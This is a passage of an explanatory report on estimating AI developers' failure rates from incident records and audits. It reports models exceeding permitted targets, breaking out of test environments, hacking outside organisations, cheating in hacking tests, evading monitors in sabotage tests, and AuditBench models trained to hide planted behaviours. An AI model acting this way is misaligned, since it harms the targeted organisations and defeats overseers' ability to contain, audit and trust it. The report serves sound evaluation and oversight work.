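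It is also unclear whether the incident belongs on Anthropic's and OpenAI's records, because AISI ran the tests and decided what internet access the models had. The behaviour is evidence about the two models, but not about how carefully their developers contain their own agents. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about both OpenAI's model and its containment, since the model broke out of OpenAI's own test environment.

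### What other developers have disclosed

Other developers have also disclosed incidents, usually late. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta both said they had found their systems hacking into places they should not have been. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, these two companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their cases months after they happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's cases to April and the announcement to 30 July. Anthropic attributes its cases to a misconfigured test that connected its models to the open internet, although they had been told there was no connection.

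| Case | Who found it | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 3 and 8 days |
| OpenAI: file uploaded without permission | OpenAI | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| OpenAI: agents sharing files online | OpenAI | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months |
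| Anthropic: breaches during misconfigured tests | Anthropic | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in AISI's exercise | AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | About a week |
| Meta: unauthorised hacking | Meta | Not public | Summer 2026 | Months |

The two cases that outsiders found became public within days, while those that the companies found themselves took months. Six cases are far too few to establish a rule, and the serious ones would have been hard to keep quiet. But the pattern is what one would expect if a company can delay disclosure only when nobody else knows. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was one of two outside testing groups that announced new cases on the same day.

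Google is missing from the table. It is a defendant in a second lawsuit, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but the four incidents that open the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Indian Express does not list Google among the developers that have reported such cases either. This is not enough evidence to estimate Google's failure rate at zero. A developer may report no incidents because it has none, runs few agents in risky conditions, fails to notice incidents or does not disclose them. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and whether to count a lack of reports against a developer is a question of fairness as much as of estimation.

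Long reporting delays also make every developer's recent record look better than it is. If incidents take up to 11 months to be reported, many of the past year's may still be missing. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim. The simplest precaution is to compare developers over a period that ended long enough ago for even the slowest developer to have reported its incidents.

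### Choosing the reference class

An analyst who has corrected the counts still has to decide which past cases to include. Statisticians call this set the reference class. For a new release from B, it could be all of B's releases, only those in the same model family, all releases from any company trained by the same method, or all releases in the industry.

Suppose B's ten releases belong to two families. Two of the four releases in the older family were failing, as was one of the six in the newer family. B trained the newer family with a method that A also used for nine releases, including both of A's failing ones. B's next release belongs to the newer family, and it passes the standard audit.

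| Reference class | Failing releases | Prior failure rate | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of B's releases | 3 of 10 | 30% | 12.5% |
| B's newer family | 1 of 6 | 17% | 6.3% |
| Same training method, at A or B | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7.7% |
| All releases by A, B and C | 5 of 53 | 9.4% | 3.4% |

All four priors are arithmetically correct, but the final estimates differ by a factor of almost four. A broad class gives steadier estimates than a narrow one because it contains more cases, but those cases are less like the new release and may have little in common with it. Pooling combines the two classes.

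The cause of the past failures is the most useful guide to choosing a reference class. If B's releases failed because its managers rush the final checks, a new model family doesn't fix that, and B's whole record is the right class. If the cause was a flaw in the training method, A's record with that method is better evidence about the new release than the record of B's older family. C has only three releases, so an analyst has to add data from the industry or from releases trained in a similar way.

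OpenAI and California are in effect arguing about the reference class. Pusateri calls misalignment a challenge that every major lab has identified, inviting the public to judge OpenAI by the industry's rate. Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI, which would make OpenAI's own record the relevant one. Both may be partly right, because the models' tendency to exceed their instructions seems widespread, while each company does its own monitoring. An analyst could use the industry's record to estimate how often models exceed their instructions, and OpenAI's to estimate how often its controls fail to contain them when they do.

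Developers have an incentive to choose the reference class that makes their failure rate look lower. B would prefer the industry's 9.4%, and A would object to being grouped with B. Analysts can limit this bias by stating which class they will use, and why, before they see the audit result.

### How records age

Old failures become less informative as models and practices change. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test, based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

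Sol's record already seems a poor guide to Astra, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and fewer flags can mean less detection instead of less misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can evade internal monitors in sabotage tests. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved just as often. The fall from 48% to zero is more impressive, but it comes from a test of one kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about when it released Astra.

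Analysts often give older cases less weight. Suppose each of B's ten releases counts for 80% as much as the one after it. The newest has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, then 0.64 and so on, for a total of 4.46. Three of the ten releases failed, so the unweighted failure rate is 30% regardless of when the failures occurred. If the failing releases were the three oldest, their combined weight is 0.51 and B's weighted failure rate is 11%. If they were the three newest, their combined weight is 2.44 and the weighted rate is 55%.

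The drawback is a smaller record, since B's ten releases now count for no more than four or five recent ones. The 80% figure also doesn't come from the data. An analyst who chose 95% would get rates of 25% and 36%, so the choice needs a reason, preferably a known change in how B builds or tests its models.

A developer's promise to change is a weak reason to lower its estimated failure rate. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that an agent escaped from OpenAI's test environment again on 20 September, after the company had introduced what it called security hardening. OpenAI reportedly noticed within minutes this time, though the training run continued for another two hours. Detection seems to have improved considerably since July, but containment allegedly failed again. The share of failures detected and the true failure rate can change at different speeds, so an analyst should update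 the two estimates separately.

Good records go out of date too. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. The years without an incident were evidence about weaker models. Likewise, A's early sound releases may need to be discounted as much as B's early failures.

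### Counting each incident once

The odds calculation multiplies the odds from the developer's record by the likelihood ratio from the audit, so it works only if the two do not rely on the same evidence. Suppose auditors examine B's new release, find nothing new, and raise a flag because of B's three earlier failures. The starting estimate of 30% already accounts for those failures, and the auditors would have raised the flag whether the new release was failing or sound. The flag's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate should stay at 30%. A reader who multiplied the odds by seven would wrongly raise it to 75%.

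Readers can count favourable evidence twice just as easily. A's prior failure rate is only 5% because of its 38 sound releases. If an auditor cites that record as a further reason for confidence in the new release, the reader should not lower the estimate again.

Real audit reports mix the two kinds of evidence. METR's observations about GPT-5.6 Sol came partly from its own work and partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. An analyst who bases OpenAI's prior on its disclosed incidents and then treats everything in METR's review as new evidence may count some events twice. The test that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face incident can also lead to double counting, though less obviously. If the prior already includes the incident, a model that repeats the behaviour on the test partly confirms what the analyst has assumed. The result is still evidence, because it is about a particular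 model and could have come out otherwise, but it is weaker evidence than a failure nobody had anticipated.

The same event can also be counted twice if it appears in more than one publication. The AISI exercise involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could appear in AISI's count and in each developer's own. Anthropic avoids this by stating that it leaves the AISI case out of its account of its incidents.

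A cut-off date prevents most of these errors. Everything known before the audit began goes into the record, and only what the auditors learned afterwards about the new release counts as an audit finding. If they discover that the new release contains the fault behind one of B's earlier failures, that discovery is a new finding and may be very strong evidence. The earlier failure itself stays in the prior, where the analyst has already counted it.

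## Comparing failure rates when observations are few

Even if every failing release is on record and none is counted twice, A's failure rate of 5% depends on only two releases, and B's 30% on three. If one more of each company's past releases had failed, A's rate would be 7.5%, B's 40% and C's 33%. The 95% interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a record, runs from 0.6% to 17% for A and from 7% to 65% for B. C's three sound releases are compatible with any rate up to about 63%.

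Analysts can steady such estimates by pooling them with other developers' records.

### Pooling with the beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model assumes that each developer has its own failure rate and that each of its releases fails independently with that probability, so its number of failing releases follows a binomial distribution. The rates vary between developers according to a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b). The larger a + b is, the more alike the developers' rates are.

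Take Beta(2, 18) as the distribution for the industry. The average failure rate is then 10%, and 95% of developers have rates between 1.3% and 26%. Before looking at a developer's record, an analyst gives each possible failure rate p a plausibility proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If k of the developer's n releases were failing, the probability of that record at rate p is proportional to

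p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k and an average of (a + k) / (a + b + n). In effect, the analyst adds 2 failing and 18 sound releases to each developer's record and then calculates the rate as usual.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing releases on record | 2 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
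| Raw rate | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Record plus the industry's 2 in 20 | 4 of 60 | 5 of 30 | 2 of 23 |
| Pooled rate | 6.7% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| 95% interval for the pooled rate | 2% to 14% | 6% to 32% | 1% to 23% |
| Updated probability after a standard pass | 2.3% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Updated probability after a standard flag | 33% | 58% | 40% |

From here on, the pooled rates replace the raw ones as the prior failure rates of A, B and C. A single rate for each developer is enough for Bayes' rule, even though the intervals are wide, because the probability that the developer's next release is failing is the average of the rates it might have, weighted by how plausible each one is.

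The pooled rate is a weighted average of the developer's raw rate and the industry's 10%. The weight on the developer's own record is n / (n + 20), where n is its number of observations, which gives 67% for A, 33% for B and 13% for C. C has the lowest raw failure rate, but A has the lowest pooled rate. Under the model, the probability that B's true rate is higher than A's is 93%. The probability that C's is higher than A's is only 59%, so the order of A and C is very uncertain.

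Pooling makes most estimates more accurate and a few less accurate. For a developer with ten releases and a true failure rate of 10%, the raw rate is typically off by 9.5 percentage points and the pooled rate by 3.2. The pooled rate is more accurate for true rates between about 3% and 30%. For a developer that is much worse than the others, the pooled estimate is too low. If B's true rate is 30%, a release that passes the audit still has a 12.5% chance of being a failing one, twice the chance calculated from the pooled rate.

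The Beta(2, 18) prior is invented, like the three companies. An analyst with real records from many developers could choose the a and b that fit them best. If there are only a few developers, the average failure rate is still fairly easy to estimate, but the spread between developers is harder, and the spread determines how strongly the model pools their records. The next table keeps the prior's average at 10% and varies the number of releases the prior counts as.

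| Prior | Worth in releases | A after a pass | B after a pass | C after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 5 | 1.9% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Beta(8, 72) | 80 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

B's release is the riskiest in every row. It is nearly five times as risky as A's in the top row, but only one and a half times as risky in the bottom row. An analyst who believes that developers are much alike will attribute most of B's poor record to bad luck.

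### AISI's study of cheating in hacking tests

Test runs far outnumber releases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), for example, measures how often models break the rules in hacking tests. It is separate from the 122-run exercise that ended in real intrusions. In each task, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while staying within a fixed scope. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model leaves that scope or does something the rules forbid. A second language model labels the transcripts. It may miss some cheating, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

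All five models cheated in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 67 cheating runs for GPT-5.4. The other counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share | 95% interval if all 475 runs are independent | 95% interval if they are worth only 95 |
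|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% | 8% to 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10% to 16% | 7% to 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% | 6% to 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% | 5% to 17% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 6% to 11% | 4% to 15% |

If the runs were independent, three of the ten pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. GPT-5.4 cheated more than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than Mythos Preview. But making ten comparisons raises the chance that at least one significant difference is due to luck. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview significant. The order of the three models in the middle could easily change if AISI ran the study again.

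The runs are probably not independent, either. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's suite has 95 narrow hacking tasks. Since 475 is five times 95, each model may have attempted each task five times. Some tasks are likely to tempt a model more than others, for example because the honest solution is very hard, and a model that cheats once on such a task will probably cheat on it again. Five attempts at one task are therefore weaker evidence about the model than single attempts at five tasks. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

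effective number of runs = runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With five attempts and a correlation of 0.3, the 475 runs are worth 216 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, every attempt at a task ends the same way and the runs are worth only 95, as in the last column of the table. All five intervals then overlap heavily. Even the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview stops being significant at the 5% level once the correlation exceeds about 0.38.

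This calculation somewhat understates how precisely the models can be compared. If all five attempted the same tasks, an analyst with the task-by-task results could compare two models on each task. That would remove the effect of tasks that tend to elicit failures from every model and recover some of the lost precision. AISI already accounts for the nesting in other work. When it estimates how long a hacking task models can complete, it draws 1,000 new samples of both tasks and runs to see how much the result varies.

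Safety testers often assume that runs are independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) estimates failure probabilities by giving a model the same prompts many times and treating each response as an independent trial. He warns that if the responses are correlated, the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic.

Results from five models cannot establish that OpenAI's models generally cheat more often than Anthropic's. OpenAI's three models cheated in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and Anthropic's two in 80 of 950 (8.4%). If all those runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 studies. But a claim about developers has to hold for the models they will build next, so the relevant sample is the five models. OpenAI's models had the three highest cheating rates, which would happen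 one time in ten if the developer made no difference and the five rates fell in random order. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are successive versions that probably share much of their training. A real difference between the companies is still plausible, because AISI thinks that training techniques strongly influence how often a model cheats.

Other tests may also rank the models differently. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but in AISI's tests Sol came second to GPT-5.4. A cheating rate also gives every cheating run the same weight, whether the model looked up a solution online or, as one did during a misconfigured task, ran code on an outside server to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems.

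These rates are per run, so none of them can serve as the prior failure rate of a release. If one cheating run is enough for a release to fail, both developers have a failure rate of 100%. If the threshold is cheating in 10% of runs, all three OpenAI releases fail and neither Anthropic release does, although GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are only 2.3 percentage points apart.

### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

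The beta-binomial model pools data from developers within an industry. AI tests often have more layers, with attempts nested within tasks, tasks within subjects and models within developers. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, estimate all the layers together and pull each estimate partway towards the average of its group.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework and software for this kind of analysis, designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 observations. Such small tests are common because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In the paper's first example, which uses much more data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because more than five times as many questions test reasoning.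 The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. The plain average suits a reader who wants to know how Claude did on this particular set of questions, and the hierarchical estimate suits one who wants coding and reasoning to count equally.

Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their model's 95% intervals and could make readers overconfident. In this example, the difference arises mostly because one standard error on each side of an average gives only about a 68% interval. An ordinary 95% interval calculated from the same counts runs from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly the same as the hierarchical model's. Pooling changes almost nothing when each subject has thousands of observations, but it matters for records like B's and C's.

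Their rule for declaring two models equivalent also needs care. They treat performance as equal if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. By that rule, A and C have equal failure rates, because A's interval (2% to 14%) lies inside C's (1% to 23%). But C's interval is wide only because C has few releases, and its true rate could be well above A's. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then check whether the data rule out one that large.

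Newer work separates two sources of variation that a single average hides. A model's results can vary between repeated attempts at the same task, and also from one task to another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides the uncertainty between the two. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) uses a beta-binomial model for test runs, which adds a parameter for variation beyond what the binomial distribution predicts. This model fitted the results much better than the binomial on both a mathematics test and a test of agents using tools.

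The distinction affects how an auditor should spend a budget, because repeating the same tasks reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that drawing a fixed number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. This estimate applies to claims about agents' work in general. An auditor looking for one particular defect would gain less from unrelated tests.

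*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty intervals and finds that methods that ignore the nesting of results within groups can produce spurious differences between models. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the next-best method, which resamples whole groups of results. The paper comes with code for the HiBayES package, so the comparison is not independent.

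Some analysts who work with small samples use conventional intervals instead of Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a tool built on such intervals, although it concedes that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies and answer the question practitioners usually think they are asking. Analysts can also test whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help with laboratory work, fitted one model that treated its five tasks separately and another that pooled them, then kept the pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fitting.

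Luettgau and colleagues mention developers as one possible layer of the model. But data from only OpenAI and Anthropic contain almost no information about how widely developers vary, so the analyst's assumption about that spread would determine how far the model pulls the two companies' estimates together.

### Lessons from hospital league tables

Hospitals and schools faced the same statistical problem when the British press turned official figures on them into league tables, as it was doing by the mid-1990s. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, in *League tables and their limitations* (1996), warned that ranks are particularly sensitive to chance and recommended giving each institution's rank its own interval. To calculate the intervals, a computer draws a plausible true rate for every institution, ranks the institutions, and repeats this many times. If a hospital ranks between 5th and 40th in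 95% of the draws, its published rank of 12th is close to meaningless.

They also describe a way to draw intervals for comparing two institutions. Two rates can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, although people often assume otherwise. If the runs are independent, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is significant at the 5% level even though their intervals overlap slightly. The method, which Goldstein had published with Michael Healy a year earlier, uses shorter intervals, so that on average two of them fail to overlap exactly when the difference is significant. For equally precise estimates, each interval extends about 1.4 standard errors on each side instead of 2.

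Adjusting for differences in patients or pupils makes comparisons fairer, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought adjusted tables kept many of the faults of the raw ones. One school may do better with weak pupils and another with strong ones, so no single ranking is right for both groups. Similarly, an AI developer's models might rarely misbehave on easy tasks but often do so on impossible ones.

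In 2005, Spiegelhalter proposed the funnel plot as an alternative to ranking. Each institution is a point, with its volume on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical one. Two curves around the overall average show how far an average institution's rate could differ from it by chance. The curves get closer together as volume increases, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Institutions far enough outside the funnel deserve an investigation, and those inside it are not ranked against each other.

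A, B and C would all be inside the funnel plot's limits. At the industry rate of 10%, a developer with ten releases has three or more failing ones about 7% of the time, so B's record is unlucky but unremarkable. A fourth failing release would have put B outside the usual 95% limits, since an average developer has four or more only about 1% of the time. B's position inside the limits is consistent with its pooled rate of 16.7%. The funnel plot shows whether a record is unusual enough to need an explanation, while pooling gives the best estimate for the next release. A developer can therefore be inside the funnel and still be more likely than its competitors to fail next time.

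With very large volumes, the funnel becomes so narrow that trivial differences look significant. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a summary for REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, describes a funnel that corrects this by no longer narrowing once it reaches a certain width. The correction is needed because adjustment for risk is never complete, so some differences between hospitals remain however many patients they treat. AI testers, who can easily produce a million runs, would need the same allowance because test conditions are never quite equal.

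### Choosing what to pool towards

Pooling estimates towards an overall average can hide a real pattern. In 2010, Jeffrey Silber and colleagues examined the model behind Hospital Compare, a website on which the American government published death rates for heart-attack patients. The model pulled each hospital's estimated death rate towards the national average, and hospitals with few patients ended up very close to it because they had little data of their own. But hospitals with few heart-attack patients had higher death rates as a group, so the model made many of them look average when their patients were at greater risk.

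Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had stated the assumption that failed here, which is that the pooled institutions are exchangeable. This means that, after suitable adjustments, there is no reason to expect any particular one to be better or worse than the rest. Small and large hospitals are no longer exchangeable once people know that small hospitals tend to do worse, so the model should pull a small hospital's estimate towards the average for small hospitals.

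C is like the small hospital. Suppose analysts find that the average failure rate is 5% for established developers and 20% for new ones, and that each prior is again worth 20 releases.

| Group used for pooling | Prior | C's pooled rate | C after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developers | Beta(1, 19) | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Whole industry | Beta(2, 18) | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| New developers | Beta(4, 16) | 17.4% | 6.6% |

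C's estimated risk varies by a factor of four across the three rows, even though its own record is the same in each. Changing the comparison group moves A's pooled rate only from 5% to 10%, because A has 40 releases of its own. The fewer releases a developer has, the more its estimate depends on which developers it is grouped with. New AI developers might fail more often because they lack experience, or less often because they build less capable models. Without data on this, the industry average is a reasonable starting point for C, and the table shows how wrong it could be. Whether it would be fair to hold other newcomers' failures against C is a separate question.

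### Records without a failure

C's record is also difficult to assess because it contains no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n sound releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. When p is small, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

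| Sound releases, none failing | Rule of three | Exact upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The shortcut is useless for three releases, and the exact limit is still high. If C's failure rate were 60%, it would still produce three sound releases in a row about one time in 16. A developer needs 59 consecutive sound releases to bring the limit just below 5%, and few will make that many before their methods change.

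Test runs accumulate quickly, and 3,000 independent runs without a failure put the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 0.1% per run. But if those runs are 50 attempts at each of 60 tasks, they may provide as little information as 60 independent runs, which would raise the limit to about 5%.

Auditors who stop testing early can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that ends a test once its results are precise enough. In nine trials, the software cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little change in the scores. As a safeguard for rare events, it treats the remaining uncertainty as five times as large when a model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time, and so continues testing for longer. None of the nine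 trials had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

The rule of three uses only the record, while the beta-binomial model needs a complete prior distribution, which an analyst may be unable to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise that Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other researchers developed for safety-critical software. The analyst commits to one statement about the failure rate, and the calculation uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

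Suppose evidence about how a developer builds and checks its models makes an analyst 90% confident that the developer's failure rate is at most 0.1%. After 20 sound releases, the analyst wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most 5%. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% prior probability that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 10% prior probability that it is just above 5%. A rate further above 5% would make 20 sound releases less likely, so the record would be stronger evidence against that rate.

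Among 1,000 such developers, 900 would have a rate of 0.1%, and about 882 of those would produce 20 sound releases in a row, since 0.999^20 is about 98%. The other 100 would have a rate of just over 5%, and about 36 of those would do the same, since 0.95^20 is about 36%. That leaves 918 developers with a clean record, and 96% of them have a rate of at most 5%. If the analyst starts with 50% confidence that a second developer's rate is at most 5%, the same calculation gives 490 out of 669, or 73%.

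| Sound releases, none failing | Starting confidence of 90% | Starting confidence of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 54% |
| 20 | 96% | 73% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 96% |

The two developers have identical records, but the second needs 64 sound releases to warrant the same confidence as the first does after 20. In both cases, 20 sound releases multiply the odds of an acceptable failure rate by at least 2.7. A clean record as short as C's barely changes those odds at either level.

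The starting confidence therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the record. Engineers can sometimes support it with a formal proof or years of experience with similar software. A claim that at most one AI release in 1,000 has a serious defect would be much harder to defend, and the 20 sound releases cannot also be used as evidence for it. By comparison, an analyst who starts from the industry prior of Beta(2, 18) is only 25% confident that a developer's failure rate is at most 5%, and 20 sound releases raise that to 59%.

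## Judging how much each audit could have detected

So far A, B and C have all had the same standard audit. With the pooled rates, A's new release has a 2.3% chance of being a failing one after a pass, and B's has a 6.3% chance. Suppose instead that B gives its auditors, who catch 90% of failing releases, several months, its internal logs and a version of the model without filters. A gives its auditors, who catch 40%, a few days and a chat window. Both teams wrongly flag 10% of sound releases, and both report no defect in the new release they audit.

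| Per 1,000 releases | A, shallow audit | B, deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Failing releases | 67 | 167 |
| Failing releases that pass | 40 | 17 |
| Sound releases that pass | 840 | 750 |
| Likelihood ratio for a pass | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Updated probability after a pass | 4.5% | 2.2% |

B's release is now the safer one, despite B's worse record. B's prior odds of failure (1 to 5) are 2.8 times A's (1 to 14). With equal false-alarm rates, B's release is safer if A's auditors miss failing releases at more than 2.8 times the rate B's auditors do. Here A's auditors miss 60% of failing releases and B's miss 10%, so the rate is six times as high.

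A likelihood ratio therefore applies only to one audit of one developer. The same team can run the same tests at two companies and detect defects at different rates, because one company gives it less access or trains its models in a way that hides defects better.

Analysts will rarely know the detection rate exactly, but they can average the plausible values. If A's auditors are equally likely to have a detection rate of 40% or 90%, the analyst should use 65%, which puts A's release at 2.7% after a pass.

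An audit flags a failing release only if four things happen. The auditors must examine the part of the system that contains the defect, the defect must appear during testing, someone must recognise it, and the auditors must report it. If each of these happens 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the detection rate is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The detection rate can't be higher than the rate for any single step, so auditors who examine only the places where 30% of defects occur can't catch more than 30% of them, however careful they are.

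### Measuring detection with planted defects

Researchers can measure how much an audit detects by planting defects in models and counting how many the auditors find. Natural defects are less suitable because nobody can count the ones that every auditor missed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used planted defects in 56 models, made by training Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some invent citations about AI safety.

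The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learned from conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour. In synthetic document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had displayed it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, either by showing them evasive answers to copy or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

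The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model at length and then named ten behaviours it suspected. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
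| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of the answer in the model's mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a ready-made auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools overall need no access to the model's internals, though tools that read or change its internal activity helped with some models. So deep access doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, at least for an agent like this one. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

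The method used to train the model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and then copied evasive answers, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and then gone through KTO. On this harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with ordinary chat, and none of the 12 improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a tool only on the easier group would badly overestimate how much confidence a pass justifies.

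The agent also often failed to use evidence it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. When the agent audited a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, one tool pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A list of impressive tools in an audit report is therefore weak evidence of a high detection rate, unless somebody has tested the auditors and the tools together.

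Planted defects are good for comparing tools, because every tool is tested on the same models, but they are much less useful for estimating how many natural defects an audit would catch. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly to have a defect may leave clearer traces than a defect that develops gradually during ordinary training, which would make their models too easy to audit. On the other hand, they trained the models to hide their defects, which a model with a natural defect may not do. Their auditor was also a single agent with a limited budget, and a team of people with several months might find much more. The main results also come from one underlying model. The figures in the table, including the 58%, should therefore not be read as detection rates for real audits.

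### False alarms

AuditBench reports success rates but no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent must also name ten suspicions in every run, so it cannot report that a model has no planted behaviour. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. An auditor who read all 16 lists would have had up to 160 suspicions to check, most of them wrong.

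Some tools can cause false alarms. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these leads. The 10% false-alarm rate in the examples is an assumption, and readers of a real audit will usually have to assume a figure too. How much the assumed rate matters depends on the audit's result. The next table keeps the detection rate at 70% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

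| False-alarm rate | A after a pass | B after a pass | A after a flag | B after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 33% | 58% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 14% | 32% |

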